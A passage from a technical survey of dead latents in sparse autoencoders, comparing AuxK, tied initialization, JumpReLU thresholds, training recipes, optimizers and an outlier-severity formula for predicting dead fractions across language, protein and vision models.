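To separate the effects of tied initialization and the AuxK loss, Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small at $k = 32$. With neither measure, up to 90% of the latents were dead, so training used up to ten times as much compute per live latent as in a fully live dictionary. Too short a window can't explain this figure, because ten million tokens produce 320 million activations, enough for about 150 per latent, and all of them occurred in the live tenth of the dictionary.

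With AuxK, tied initialization or both, the number of dead latents rose sharply early in training and then generally fell. The team attributes most of the improvement to using the two together. They plot each run but give no percentage for either measure alone, so the paper doesn't show precisely how much each contributed.

However, dead latents became less common under tied initialization alone, even though nothing in the loss gave them a gradient. They could return only because other weights changed, which is what one would expect if most of them were dead-by-TopK.

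The later study *Explanations that Transfer* isolates the effect of AuxK better, because it trains dictionaries of width 9,216 with and without the loss, all initialized with tied encoders and decoders. (The dead fractions given for this study in the first section come from the runs without AuxK.) AuxK reduced the number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38 at $k = 64$, and from 1,296 to 184 at $k = 128$. Tied initialization therefore did not prevent widespread death on these text embeddings, but AuxK repaired most of it. Oddly, more latents stayed dead with AuxK at the larger $k$, possibly because more active latents leave a smaller residual, which gives the dead ones less to learn from.

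Those counts also show when AuxK is worth the extra compute. It multiplied the number of live latents by 1.41 at $k = 64$ but by only 1.14 at $k = 128$. If the extra compute is 10%, as at OpenAI, compute per live latent fell by 22% at $k = 64$ and by about 4% at $k = 128$. At $k = 256$, only 4% of latents were dead without AuxK, so even reviving all of them would not have lowered the compute per live latent.

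### Sixteen million latents

For the GPT-4 dictionary, a dead fraction of 7% and an overhead of 10% give

$$\frac{1.10}{1 - 0.07} \approx 1.18 ,$$

so each live latent cost about 18% more than in a dictionary that needed no AuxK and had no dead latents. AuxK paid for itself if more than about 15% of latents would have died without it. That seems very likely given the 2-million-latent test, but OpenAI did not report a run at full width without AuxK.

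The table compares this dictionary with the widest one for Claude 3 Sonnet.

| | Sonnet, 34 million latents | GPT-4, 16 million latents |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | 65% | 7% |
| Live latents | 11.7 million | About 15 million |
| Relative cost per live latent | 2.86 | 1.18 |
| Layer | Middle | Five-sixths of the way through |
| Sparsity | ReLU with L1 penalty | TopK |
| Starting encoder rows | Parallel to the columns | Parallel to the columns |
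| Added loss for dead latents | None | AuxK |
| Bias subtracted at the input | No | Yes |
| Scaling of activations | One constant for all vectors | Each vector to length 1 |

OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary had more live latents than the 34-million-latent Sonnet dictionary, despite being about half as wide. The difference in width explains little of the gap in the share of dead latents. If the Sonnet trend held between 4 million and 34 million latents, a Sonnet dictionary with 16 million latents would have been about 57% dead, with about 2.3 latents in total for each live one.

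It is unclear which difference matters most. Tied initialization can't explain the different results, since both groups used it. TopK may not explain them either. Gao and colleagues also trained ReLU dictionaries for comparison, with resampling on GPT-2 and a gradually rising L1 penalty on GPT-4, and these generally had as few dead latents as the TopK ones or fewer. But the main comparisons at a fixed width used 32,768 or 131,072 latents, far fewer than the dictionaries in which Anthropic's recipe left many latents dead.

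That leaves AuxK as the most plausible cause, though the subtracted bias may also contribute, since it lets the pre-activations of dead latents shift. The models, layers and amounts of training also differ, and Anthropic hasn't published how many tokens it trained its Sonnet dictionaries on. Neither group has published a ReLU dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4 or a Sonnet dictionary trained with AuxK, either of which would settle much of the question.

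The GPT-4 result weakens the idea that latents died in the Sonnet dictionaries because wide dictionaries have too little data per latent. The 16-million-latent GPT-4 dictionary was trained on 40 billion tokens, or about 2,500 per latent. That is a sixth of what Gemma Scope's million-latent dictionaries had, yet 93% of the latents stayed alive. A shortage of data therefore doesn't have to kill latents, though it may still limit what they learn.

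The 7% of latents that were dead might also have fallen with more training. The team did not have the compute to train this dictionary to convergence, and in smaller tests the number of dead latents kept falling after an early peak. The team also noticed, but did not formally test, that lowering the learning rate late in a run reduced the number of dead latents.

A dictionary whose latents are mostly live can still miss much of what the activations contain. When the reconstruction replaces GPT-4's activations, the model predicts text only about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The usual measure, which uses zeroed activations as its baseline, gives the same dictionary a score of 98.2%. The team considers that score misleading because zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

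### AuxK since 2024

AuxK or something like it is now a standard part of TopK training. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that at least 99% of latents were alive with the loss on, but 61% to 83% were dead in standard dictionaries with it off. Others have kept the basic method and changed its details, which can affect the results.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied how intervening on one latent changes which latents are active at the next layer of Pythia-70M. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, used AuxK for cross-layer transcoders on the language model Qwen3-8B. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* applied AuxK to GraphCast, a Google DeepMind weather-forecasting model.

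| Study | Width | Active per input | Counts as dead after | Dead latents picked per input | Reported dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model | 2,048 to 16,384 | 16 to 256 | 5 million vectors | 512 | Over 10% in some runs |
| Li | 16,384 | 32 | 10 million vectors | 256 | At most 3 latents |
| Zhuo and colleagues | 32,768 in each of 36 layers | 360 across all layers | 8.2 million tokens | 360 | 3.0% to 3.2% |

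Li's figure is remarkably low, and it held in all eight runs at each of two layers. But AuxK probably contributed little to it. The loss was off at the first 12 of 14 recorded checkpoints because no latent was dead. The first ten of those are weak evidence, because no latent can count as dead until training has used 10 million vectors, but the other two, at around 20 million and 50 million vectors, show a real absence of dead latents. AuxK may have been active briefly between checkpoints. The conditions were also favourable, since the latents started tied, the code subtracted the mean activation from the input, and the average latent activated once in 512 inputs.

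Conditions were harder in the weather study, where the average latent in the sparsest and widest dictionary activated only once in 1,024 inputs. The smaller $k$ was, the longer AuxK took to revive latents, especially in wide dictionaries. The amount of data needed for 90% of latents to be alive followed roughly a power law in $k$. A small $k$ raises the score that a dead latent must beat, and AuxK does not directly lower that score.

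Two details of the implementation may have made matters worse. As printed, the study's formula adds the shared bias $b$ to the dead latents' output before comparing it with the residual. Some versions of ghost gradients had the same fault. If the code does this too, part of the dead latents' output goes to cancelling $b$ instead of reconstructing what the live ones miss. The inactivity window is also short. GraphCast produces 40,962 vectors for each six-hourly snapshot, so 5 million vectors cover only about 30 days of weather. If training went through the snapshots in order, a latent for a seasonal pattern could count as dead for much of every year.

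Implementations also differ on negative pre-activations. Li sets them to zero, so a dead latent whose pre-activation is negative on every input gets no gradient from AuxK. Zhuo and colleagues keep the negative values, so every latent that AuxK selects gets a gradient. Setting negative values to zero may be one reason why, as Simon and colleagues found, AuxK helps at moderate outlier severity but not when the mean activation is very large.

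The transcoder results show that AuxK can keep most latents alive without tied initialization. Transcoders have no natural way to tie the weights, because the encoder and decoder columns work on different activations. Zhuo and colleagues initialized the two sets of weights independently at random. However, they also used another safeguard. They began training with 3,600 active latents per token and reduced the number to 360 over the first quarter of the run, which gave latents time to learn a useful direction while more of them could be active.

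Their comparison dictionary with JumpReLU ended with 41.2% of latents dead. This result doesn't isolate the effect of AuxK, because the JumpReLU dictionary used a different added loss for dead latents and controlled sparsity with a penalty instead of fixing the number of active latents. The team found that many latents died when the penalty reduced the number of active latents too quickly, and they had to repeat training runs to find a penalty strength that reduced it gradually.

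## JumpReLU dictionaries: starting biases, small penalties and training schedules

Zhuo and colleagues trained a JumpReLU dictionary for comparison, and 41% of its latents were dead at the end of training. But other teams have trained JumpReLU dictionaries that had few dead latents, without using resampling or AuxK. Much of the difference seems to come from how training starts and how fast the sparsity penalty rises.

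### How a threshold can kill a latent

A JumpReLU latent activates only when its pre-activation exceeds its threshold $\theta_i$. It can therefore die because its pre-activations fall, as a ReLU latent can, or because its threshold rises above them.

Although the threshold has no useful gradient on a single input, the average loss over many inputs changes smoothly, since a slightly higher threshold switches the latent off on a few more of them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this change with a straight-through estimator, which replaces a zero derivative with an approximate one. If $\lambda$ is the penalty per active latent and $\varepsilon$ is the width of a band around the threshold (the bandwidth), the estimated gradient is

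$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_i} \approx \frac{2\theta_i\, e \cdot v_i - \lambda}{\varepsilon} \quad \text{if } |z_i - \theta_i| < \frac{\varepsilon}{2}, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The first term estimates how much the reconstruction error would increase if the latent switched off, and the second is the penalty that would be removed. When the penalty is larger, the gradient is negative, so the threshold rises.

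Suppose a latent detects a concept that always appears with strength 1, and no other latent covers it. Let $\theta = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.4$ and $\lambda = 4$. While the latent is active it reconstructs the concept perfectly, so $e \cdot v_i = 0$ and the gradient is $-4/0.4 = -10$. The threshold rises past 1 and the latent switches off. Now $e \cdot v_i = 1$, but the gradient is still about $-5$, so the threshold keeps rising until it reaches 1.2. The pre-activation of 1 then lies outside the band and the latent gets no gradient. At $\lambda = 4$, switching off lowers the loss, because it adds 1 to the squared error but removes a penalty of 4. If $\lambda$ later fell to 0.5, switching the latent back on would lower the loss, but it would still get no gradient.

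In this design the sparsity penalty trains only the thresholds. The encoder and decoder weights are trained only on reconstruction error, so the penalty can't push a latent's pre-activations down, whereas an L1 penalty does so every time the latent activates. The threshold also stops rising once it reaches a range that contains no pre-activations, which can be the gap between values close to zero and clearly large ones. These two properties may be why JumpReLU dictionaries often have few dead latents.

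A small $\varepsilon$ makes the gradient noisy because few inputs fall inside the band, while a large one includes inputs that give little information about what happens at the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried several values and chose 0.001, for activations scaled to a mean squared length of 1. In an online discussion, *JumpReLU SAEs early access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, a member of the team suspects that this single value is too small for some latents and too large for others. Larger batches and momentum, which should both reduce noise, didn't help much.

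### Anthropic's recipe of January 2025

Anthropic's version changes both the starting point and the penalties. In the notation used so far, with $m$ input dimensions and $n$ latents, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda_S \sum_i \tanh(4 f_i \lVert v_i \rVert) + \lambda_P \sum_i \max(0,\, \theta_i - f_i)\, \lVert v_i \rVert .$$

The tanh term approximates a count of active latents. It rises steeply for weak activations and levels off near 1 for strong ones, so training has little reason to shrink a strong activation. The last term is the "pre-act" penalty on inactive latents. The recipe goes as follows:

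1. Scale the activations so that their average length is $\sqrt{m}$.
2. Draw each entry of the decoder columns at random between $-1/\sqrt{m}$ and $1/\sqrt{m}$. Set each encoder row to $m/n$ times its column.
3. Start the thresholds at 0.1, with a bandwidth of 2.
4. Use a sample of the data to set each encoder bias so that the latent activates on a fraction $10{,}000/n$ of inputs.
5. Train with Adam in batches of 32,768, with a learning rate of about 0.0002 that falls to zero over the last 20% of training.
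6. Raise $\lambda_S$ steadily from zero to about 20 over the whole of training, and keep $\lambda_P$ at 0.000003.

Anthropic says it did not extensively ablate these choices. It thinks the bias rule is important for avoiding dead latents and found the pre-act penalty "extremely helpful", but it did not publish the fraction of dead latents with and without each.

### The bias rule at one width

For a dictionary of 131,072 latents, the target is $10{,}000 / 131{,}072$, or 7.6% of inputs. In a sample of 100,000 inputs, suppose $q_i$ is the value that $w_i \cdot x$ exceeds for 7,629 of them. Setting $b_i = \theta_i - q_i$ then puts exactly those inputs above the threshold, so every latent starts with thousands of inputs to learn from, whatever its random direction.

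The rule also cancels the constant that the average activation adds to $w_i \cdot x$, because $q_i$ shifts by the same amount. Without this correction, a latent whose row $w_i$ points away from a large average activation could start out dead.

For example, suppose $m = 4{,}096$ and the activations have no preferred direction. Each encoder row then has length 0.018, and $w_i \cdot x$ varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.018. The cutoff $q_i$ is about 0.026 and the bias is about 0.074, so nearly all pre-activations are positive and just below the threshold. They are well inside the band from $-0.9$ to 1.1, so every input gives every threshold a gradient at the start of training.

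About 10,000 latents are active on each input, and together they produce a reconstruction that points roughly along the input with about 30% of its length. At a width of 34 million, the reconstruction would be about half as long as the input. A similar calculation for the April 2024 recipe gave an initial reconstruction 41 times too long at that width, a problem the new rules remove.

These figures assume that the threshold itself starts at 0.1. Anthropic's formulas write the threshold as $\exp(t)$ and start $t$ at 0.1, which, taken literally, would make the starting threshold 1.1 and the initial reconstruction about three times as long as the input. *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the documentation for the SAELens training library, sets the starting threshold to 0.1 to match Anthropic, which seems the more sensible reading.

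The rule has limits for both small and large dictionaries. Below 10,000 latents the target exceeds 100%, and at 16,384 it's 61%, which is too high to be sparse. At 34 million it falls to 0.03%, so a sample of 100,000 inputs would contain only about 30 activations per latent, and the starting frequencies would be imprecise.

### What the pre-act penalty does

As printed, the pre-act penalty depends on the latent's output $f_i$. When the latent is inactive, $f_i$ is zero and stays zero if the pre-activation changes slightly. The penalty then equals $\lambda_P \theta_i \lVert v_i \rVert$, which training can lower only by reducing the threshold or shortening the decoder column. A lower threshold can revive a latent whose pre-activations are positive but too small, but not one whose pre-activations are always negative, because the threshold never falls below zero.

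The penalty's name suggests that the formula should contain the pre-activation $z_i$ instead:

$$\lambda_P \sum_i \max(0,\, \theta_i - z_i)\, \lVert v_i \rVert .$$

Anthropic also says that the penalty provides a gradient whenever a latent is inactive, and that straight-through gradients reach all the weights, not just the thresholds. Those gradients could make the printed version work, at least for pre-activations inside the band, but the derivative Anthropic prints for the pre-activation is zero everywhere below the threshold. Google DeepMind's team had tried sending such gradients to the other weights and found that this worked less well than training the thresholds alone. SAELens also calls the term a pre-act loss and recommends Anthropic's coefficient of 0.000003, but its training guide doesn't give a formula that would settle the question.

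With $z_i$ in the formula, the gradients on an inactive latent are

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_i} = \frac{\partial}{\partial b_i} = -\lambda_P \lVert v_i \rVert, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial w_i} = -\lambda_P \lVert v_i \rVert\, x .$$

The upward push is equally strong however far the latent is below its threshold, whereas ghost gradients weaken sharply for the latents furthest from activating.

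Latent 2 from the earlier examples has direction $(0, 1)$, bias $-4$ and pre-activations of $-3$ and $-1$ on the inputs $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$. The printed formula leaves its encoder unchanged. The version with $z_i$ raises the bias and moves the encoder row in the direction of the average input, $(2, 2)$. If Adam moves each encoder weight and the bias by 0.01 per step, both pre-activations rise by 0.05 per step, and the one on $(1, 3)$ passes a threshold of 0.1 after 23 steps. By then the row has turned about 11 degrees towards the average input.

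The method's weakness is that it moves the rows of all dead latents towards the same average, and raises their pre-activations in much the same way. AuxK trains dead latents to reconstruct the residual left by the live ones, whereas this penalty contains no information about that residual. A revived latent has to learn something useful from the ordinary loss before the sparsity penalty switches it off again, and several may start firing again on the same inputs.

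The tiny coefficient matters less than its size suggests, because a latent that has been dead for a long time gets no other gradient, so Adam cancels the coefficient, as it does with AuxK. At a learning rate of 0.0002, the bias alone would rise by 1 over 5,000 steps, or about 164 million tokens.

The pre-act penalty's coefficient does matter for live latents, because the penalty applies to them on every input where they are inactive. If a latent activates with strength 1 on one input in 100,000, then at $\lambda_S = 20$ the tanh term's average downward push on its pre-activation is about 0.000001 per input, a third of the upward push from the pre-act penalty. For an equally strong latent that activates on one input in 1,000, the downward push is about 36 times the upward one. The pre-act penalty therefore protects rare latents most. It adds almost no compute because the encoder already calculates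 every pre-activation.

Another public example, the Kempner Institute's *Dead codes*, uses pre-activations explicitly. It takes the latents that never activate in the current batch and subtracts their average pre-activation from the loss, which also gives a constant upward push. Unlike Anthropic's penalty, it has no effect on a latent that activates on at least one input in the batch. But in a batch of 4,096 inputs, a healthy latent that activates on one input in 10,000 would count as dead about two-thirds of the time.

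### How well the recipe works

The contributors who added Anthropic's recipe to SAELens report that it is much easier to use than Google DeepMind's. Changing the sparsity coefficient changes L0 as expected, and training works without a huge number of tokens. With DeepMind's recipe, they typically saw L0 hardly move until after more than a billion training tokens. SAELens recommends training that recipe on at least 2 billion tokens, and using a wider band if L0 doesn't fall.

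They also ran two benchmarks, neither of which measured dead latents. In a toy model with a known number of active concepts per input, the SAE's L0 tended to settle at the correct value across a range of sparsity coefficients, though less consistently than with an L1 penalty. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they tested how well a simple classifier could detect a concept from only 16 latents. The Anthropic-style dictionaries did better at high L0 than those trained with BatchTopK, which keeps the largest pre-activations across a whole batch. These results support the recipe as a whole but not the claim that it prevents latents from dying.

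The bandwidth probably explains much of the difference in how fast L0 responds. Google DeepMind scales activations to length 1, while Anthropic scales them to length $\sqrt{m}$. For $m = 4{,}096$, Anthropic's bandwidth of 2 corresponds to 0.031 in Google DeepMind's units, which is 31 times Google DeepMind's bandwidth of 0.001. With Google DeepMind's bandwidth and starting weights, only about 2.5% of inputs would initially fall inside a given latent's band.

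### Google DeepMind's recipe

To limit dead latents in Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues use tied initialization with unit-length columns and gradually increase the learning rate and the sparsity penalty. They don't use a separate loss for dead latents or resample them. McDougall and colleagues kept most of this approach for Gemma Scope 2.

| | Anthropic, January 2025 | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
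|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder biases at the start | Set from data | Zero | Zero |
| Encoder rows at the start | $m/n$ times the column | Equal to the column | Equal to the column |
| Starting threshold | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Bandwidth | 2 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Sparsity penalty rises over | The whole run | 10,000 steps | 50,000 steps |
| Peak learning rate | About 0.0002 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Learning-rate changes | Falls over the last 20% | Rises over the first 1,000 steps | Rises over the first 1,000 steps |
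| Batch size | 32,768 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Loss for inactive latents | Pre-act penalty | None | None described |

About half of all latents start active on a typical input when the biases are zero and the threshold is close to zero. Under the formula used for the Sonnet dictionaries, the initial reconstruction would be 16 times as long as the input at a width of 131,072 and $m = 4{,}096$.

Such a start evidently doesn't have to kill latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained dictionaries of that width on Gemma 2 9B with nearly the same recipe, for 8 billion tokens each. They counted a latent as dead if it activated on fewer than one in 10 million tokens, in a sample of about 10 million, and found few dead latents at all three layers tested. Learning-rate warmup may help by keeping the first corrections small, but the team did not test this separately.

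The same experiments show that tied initialization and warm-ups aren't enough by themselves to prevent dead latents. The team also trained Gated SAEs, an earlier design in which one set of scores determines which latents activate and another sets their strength. These had the same tied initialization, learning-rate warm-up and 10,000-step rise in the sparsity penalty, and the team also resampled dead latents. With the original L1 penalty, about 40% of their latents were still dead at layer 20.

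Training no longer needed resampling with a modified Gated loss that weights the L1 penalty by decoder column length, as Anthropic's April 2024 recipe does. This version also started with shorter columns and let an auxiliary loss train the decoder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. It still suggests that the form of the penalty matters at least as much as how gradually it rises.

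### The size of the learning rate

Bricken and colleagues listed a high learning rate among the causes of dead latents, and Adam makes it especially dangerous for latents that rarely fire. Adam divides each gradient by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. When a latent receives a gradient after a long period without any, only a thousandth of that gradient's square enters the average at the usual decay rate of 0.999. The latent's weights then move by about 32 times the learning rate.

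At Gemma Scope's learning rate of 0.00007, that is 0.0022 per weight. If the input has length 1 and 4,096 dimensions, the update can change the latent's pre-activation on it by about 0.11. If 100 equally strong, orthogonal latents reconstruct that input, each activation is only 0.1. One update in the wrong direction could therefore silence a rare latent on the input that had just activated it.

Gao and colleagues varied the learning rate and dictionary width, and found that the largest rate at which training converged was proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the dictionary width. A dictionary eight times as wide therefore needed a rate about 2.8 times lower. Widening a dictionary without lowering the rate may make training unstable, which is easy to mistake for an effect of width itself. They measured convergence and reconstruction error, so their results don't give a rate above which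 latents die.

One direct but informal report comes from a practitioner who stacked several TopK layers on a small language model and found that dead latents became more common as layers were added. Lowering the learning rate a little reduced them to around 3% without hurting performance.

### Lowering the rate late in training

Gao and colleagues tried several schedules that lower the learning rate, but none consistently reduced the number of tokens needed to converge. They informally observed that lowering the rate reduced the number of dead latents in an SAE previously trained for the lowest error at a fixed compute budget.

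These findings are compatible because the schedule tests measured training speed, whereas the observation concerned dead latents in a run that had stopped short of convergence. Such runs also used higher learning rates (the best rate for a fixed budget was about four times the best rate for training to convergence), so smaller steps at the end could help them more. A lower rate could let dead-by-TopK latents return as the live latents' pre-activations settle, but Gao and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

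They also kept a running average of the SAE's weights over roughly the last 1,000 steps, which smooths out noise much as a falling learning rate does. The averaging let them use slightly higher learning rates, and it may be one reason their decay schedules brought no further gain in speed.

Anthropic's recipes lower the learning rate over the last fifth of training. In the January 2025 version, the sparsity penalty reaches its maximum just as the learning rate reaches zero, so the penalty is strongest when each step is smallest and can do the least harm to latents. This seems sensible, but it's a practitioner's choice rather than the result of a published comparison.

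### Reaching the final sparsity slowly

Warm-ups for the sparsity penalty vary widely in length. Gemma Scope's lasts 10,000 steps, or 41 million tokens, which is 1% of training for its narrowest dictionaries and 0.3% for its widest. Gemma Scope 2 extended the warm-up to 205 million tokens, and Anthropic's lasts for the whole run. Zhuo and colleagues saw latents die when L0 fell too fast, which supports raising the penalty slowly. None of these teams published dead fractions for the same dictionary trained with a short and a long warm-up.

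Gemma Scope 2 also replaced the penalty on the number of active latents with a squared penalty on that number's distance from a target L0. The multi-layer dictionaries start from latents already trained on single layers. For these dictionaries, McDougall and colleagues set the target high at first and lowered it over 50,000 steps to keep training stable at the lower final L0.

The equivalent in a TopK SAE is to start with a large $k$ and lower it, as Zhuo and colleagues did. With 131,072 latents and $k = 32$, the average latent activates on one input in 4,096, or once per batch of 4,096 inputs. Starting at $k = 320$ raises that to ten times per batch.

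Dictionaries trained at a fixed $k$ tend to have fewer dead latents when $k$ is larger. In *Explanations that Transfer*, dictionaries of 3,072 latents trained on text embeddings from the BGE model had 5.5% of latents dead at $k = 64$ and 1.2% at $k = 128$. Doubling $k$ again did not clearly lower the share further. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, widening the sparsest dictionaries had no measurable effect on the validation loss, possibly because training failed to revive their dead latents.

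These comparisons don't show whether latents that are alive at a large $k$ survive when $k$ falls. Users of EleutherAI's training library sparsify report success in fixing dead latents by steadily lowering $k$, but they gave no figures. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) lowers $k$ over the first half of training. For the last 20% of training, it fixes which entries of its sparse weight matrix may be nonzero, which stabilizes convergence. It doesn't report how many latents were dead in a run without the schedule.

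Another researcher, replying to the sparsify users, described a small penalty that keeps the latents' average pre-activations close to one another, and reported that it nearly eliminated dead latents with little increase in error. The penalty resembles Anthropic's bias rule but acts throughout training instead of only at the start.

### Optimizers other than Adam

In plain gradient descent, a latent that activates on a hundredth as many inputs as another learns about a hundredth as fast. Adam partly corrects this, so a latent with a gradient in one batch out of 100 moves, on average, about a tenth as fast as one with an equally large gradient in every batch.

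In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) remove the dependence by rescaling the decoder's updates using the Fisher information, which measures how much a change in the weights alters the probabilities the model assigns to data. They prove that rare and common latents then have the same learning rate near a solution. Their model, BeFOND, detected rare concepts in artificial data with few misses or false alarms. On Gemma 2 2B, with 524,000 latents, it matched Gemma Scope's dictionaries at detecting concepts after about 6 million tokens, compared with their 8 billion. BeFOND also replaces the encoder with an iterative procedure, so that result can't be attributed to the rescaled updates alone.

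Muon, a recent optimizer for weight matrices, also evens out learning. It takes a running average of the gradient matrix and rescales it so that all its independent directions (singular vectors) have equal strength. Patterns with small gradients then get updates as large as those for patterns with large gradients. Signum, a simpler optimizer, uses only the sign of each averaged gradient, so every weight moves by the same amount.

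The sparsify users report that either optimizer helped to fix dead latents and cut training time by about half, but they give no dead fractions. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* reports that Muon sometimes converged up to five times as fast as Adam, but this result concerns speed in a different kind of autoencoder. Neither report separates the optimizer's effect on dead latents from the effect of the schedule used with it.

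*Aurora* (2026) found, however, that Muon itself can leave dead neurons in language models. Muon equalizes the size of a matrix's update across directions but not across rows, and each row belongs to one neuron. In the models studied, some neurons received updates of about average size, while the others received updates near zero. U-NorMuon, a variant that also normalizes the rows, eliminated the dead neurons in every setting tested and lowered the validation loss.

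An SAE's encoder could be more prone to this problem because it has far more rows than columns. With 131,072 latents and 4,096 input dimensions, the rows of Muon's update have an average squared length of only 1/32, and a few thousand latents could account for most of the total squared length. Muon also can't revive a latent that gets no gradient, because a row of zeros in the gradient average stays zero after the rescaling. At best, Muon keeps latents from dying.

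## Protein and vision models: latents that are dead before training starts

Learning rates, penalties and schedules affect which latents die during training, but in some models most latents are dead at the first step. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with the same settings on a range of models and found almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% dead on AlphaFold3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the structures of proteins and other molecules. Within ESM3, a protein language model, the dead fraction ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

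The team trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents and $k = 64$, trying several learning rates for each model and keeping the run with the lowest reconstruction error. They could train an SAE with no dead latents on every language model tested, but on many protein and vision models even the best settings left most latents dead. In the worst cases, at least 75% of latents were still dead with AuxK.

Biological data doesn't always cause this problem. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports TopK SAEs for all 18 layers of Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells, with at most 70 of 4,608 latents (1.5%) dead at any layer. The cause must therefore lie in the activations of particular models and layers.

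### A constant offset

In the layers with many dead latents, a few dimensions have large values that barely change from one input to the next. A small encoder weight on one of these dimensions can kill a latent by acting like a large negative bias. In the first section's example, the inputs were $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$, and latent 2 was stuck because its encoder bias was $-4$. If we replace that bias with a third input coordinate that always equals 10, and give the latent the encoder row $(0, 1, -0.4)$, the third coordinate adds $-4$ to both pre-activations, so they are again $-3$ and $-1$.

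More generally, let $\mu$ be the mean activation. If all biases start at zero, each pre-activation is the sum of a constant shift and a signal that varies with the input:

$$z_i = \underbrace{w_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{signal}} .$$

When the mean is large, the shift it causes in a latent's pre-activation outweighs the signal from the individual input. A latent whose row points away from the mean has a negative pre-activation on every input, so it is dead-by-ReLU. A latent whose row points strongly towards the mean has a high pre-activation on every input. In a TopK SAE, the few latents with the largest shifts fill all $k$ places on every input. Latents with smaller positive shifts never activate, so they are dead-by-TopK. Only latents whose rows are nearly at a right angle to the mean respond mainly to the input's content.

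Simon and colleagues measure the problem using outlier severity, $\gamma = \lVert \mu \rVert / \lVert \sigma \rVert$, where $\sigma$ is the vector of each dimension's standard deviation. In the example, $\mu = (2, 2, 10)$ and $\sigma = (1, 1, 0)$, so $\gamma$ is about 7.3.

### Predicting the dead fraction

If we assume that each encoder row is a random unit vector in $m$ dimensions, we can use $\gamma$ to calculate the fraction of latents that start out dead.

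1. The dot product of a random direction with a fixed vector is approximately normal, with mean zero and a standard deviation of the vector's length divided by $\sqrt{m}$. Across latents, the shifts therefore have a standard deviation of $\lVert \mu \rVert / \sqrt{m}$.
2. The average squared length of $x - \mu$ is the sum of the variances, $\lVert \sigma \rVert^2$. Across inputs, a typical latent's signal therefore has a standard deviation of $\lVert \sigma \rVert / \sqrt{m}$.
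3. Among $N$ inputs, the largest signal is about $C$ standard deviations above zero, where $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$ and $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $a$. For $N = 100{,}000$, $C$ is 4.26.
4. A latent is dead-by-ReLU if even the largest signal can't cancel its negative shift, which means that its shift is below $-C \lVert \sigma \rVert / \sqrt{m}$.

Dividing that limit by the standard deviation of the shifts gives

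$$P(\text{dead-by-ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

The number of dimensions cancels out, so the same $\gamma$ predicts the same dead fraction in narrow and wide models.

In a TopK SAE, a latent has to beat the other latents as well as zero. When $\gamma$ is large, the latents with the $k$ largest shifts win on almost every input, so the pre-activation needed to win is nearly constant. It lies $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/n)$ standard deviations above the average shift, which changes the formula to

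$$P(\text{dead-by-TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

As derived, this counts every latent that never reaches the top $k$, including those that are always negative. For 8,192 latents and $k = 64$, $t_k$ is 2.42.

| γ | Always negative | Never in the top 64 of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 20 | 42% | 98.6% |
| No upper limit | 50% | 99.2% |

The dead-by-ReLU fraction has a limit of 50% because half of all random directions point away from the mean. For TopK, only the $k$ latents best aligned with the mean survive in the limit. Widening a TopK dictionary also raises the predicted dead fraction, from 84% with 8,192 latents to 97% with 131,072 when $\gamma = 3$ and $k = 64$. The dead-by-ReLU fraction doesn't depend on width.

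Most of these latents would still count as dead over a longer window. Increasing $N$ from 100,000 to 10 million raises $C$ only to 5.2, which lowers the dead-by-ReLU fraction at $\gamma = 8$ from 30% to 26%. The measured dead fraction also stopped falling at about 100,000 inputs.

### How well the formula fits

Simon and colleagues first tested the formula on artificial data, where they could set $\gamma$ directly. Each input had 50 dimensions and combined 5 of 100 known directions, plus a constant value in one dimension. The dead fraction rose with $\gamma$ in every case, and the dead-by-ReLU fraction matched the formula closely. The TopK formula became accurate above $\gamma = 3$. The curves were the same when the team changed the spread of the data instead of the mean, which confirms that the dead fraction depends on their ratio.

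They then measured $\gamma$ and the dead fraction in untrained SAEs for 454 layers of 19 language, vision, protein and DNA models. The rank correlation between the two was 0.82 for dead-by-ReLU latents and 0.89 for dead-by-TopK latents, where 1 would mean that $\gamma$ puts the layers in exact order of dead fraction. This is strong evidence for the formula, especially since it has no parameters fitted to the data. For AlphaFold3, where $\gamma$ is about 15, the TopK formula predicts that 98% of latents are dead at the start, and they measured the same fraction.

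The correlations depend on how one measures $\gamma$. The team normalized each activation vector before computing it, though they trained the SAEs on the original activations. Multiplying an input by a positive number doesn't change the ranking of its pre-activations, so differences in length between inputs shouldn't affect which latents reach the top $k$. But a few very long vectors inflate $\sigma$ and make $\gamma$ look too small. In the vision model DINOv3-7B, normalization raised $\gamma$ by a factor of 5 in the median layer and 17 in the most extreme one. Without it, layers of that model with higher $\gamma$ tended to have fewer dead latents, with a correlation of $-0.61$, so computing $\gamma$ from raw activations could lead to the wrong conclusion.

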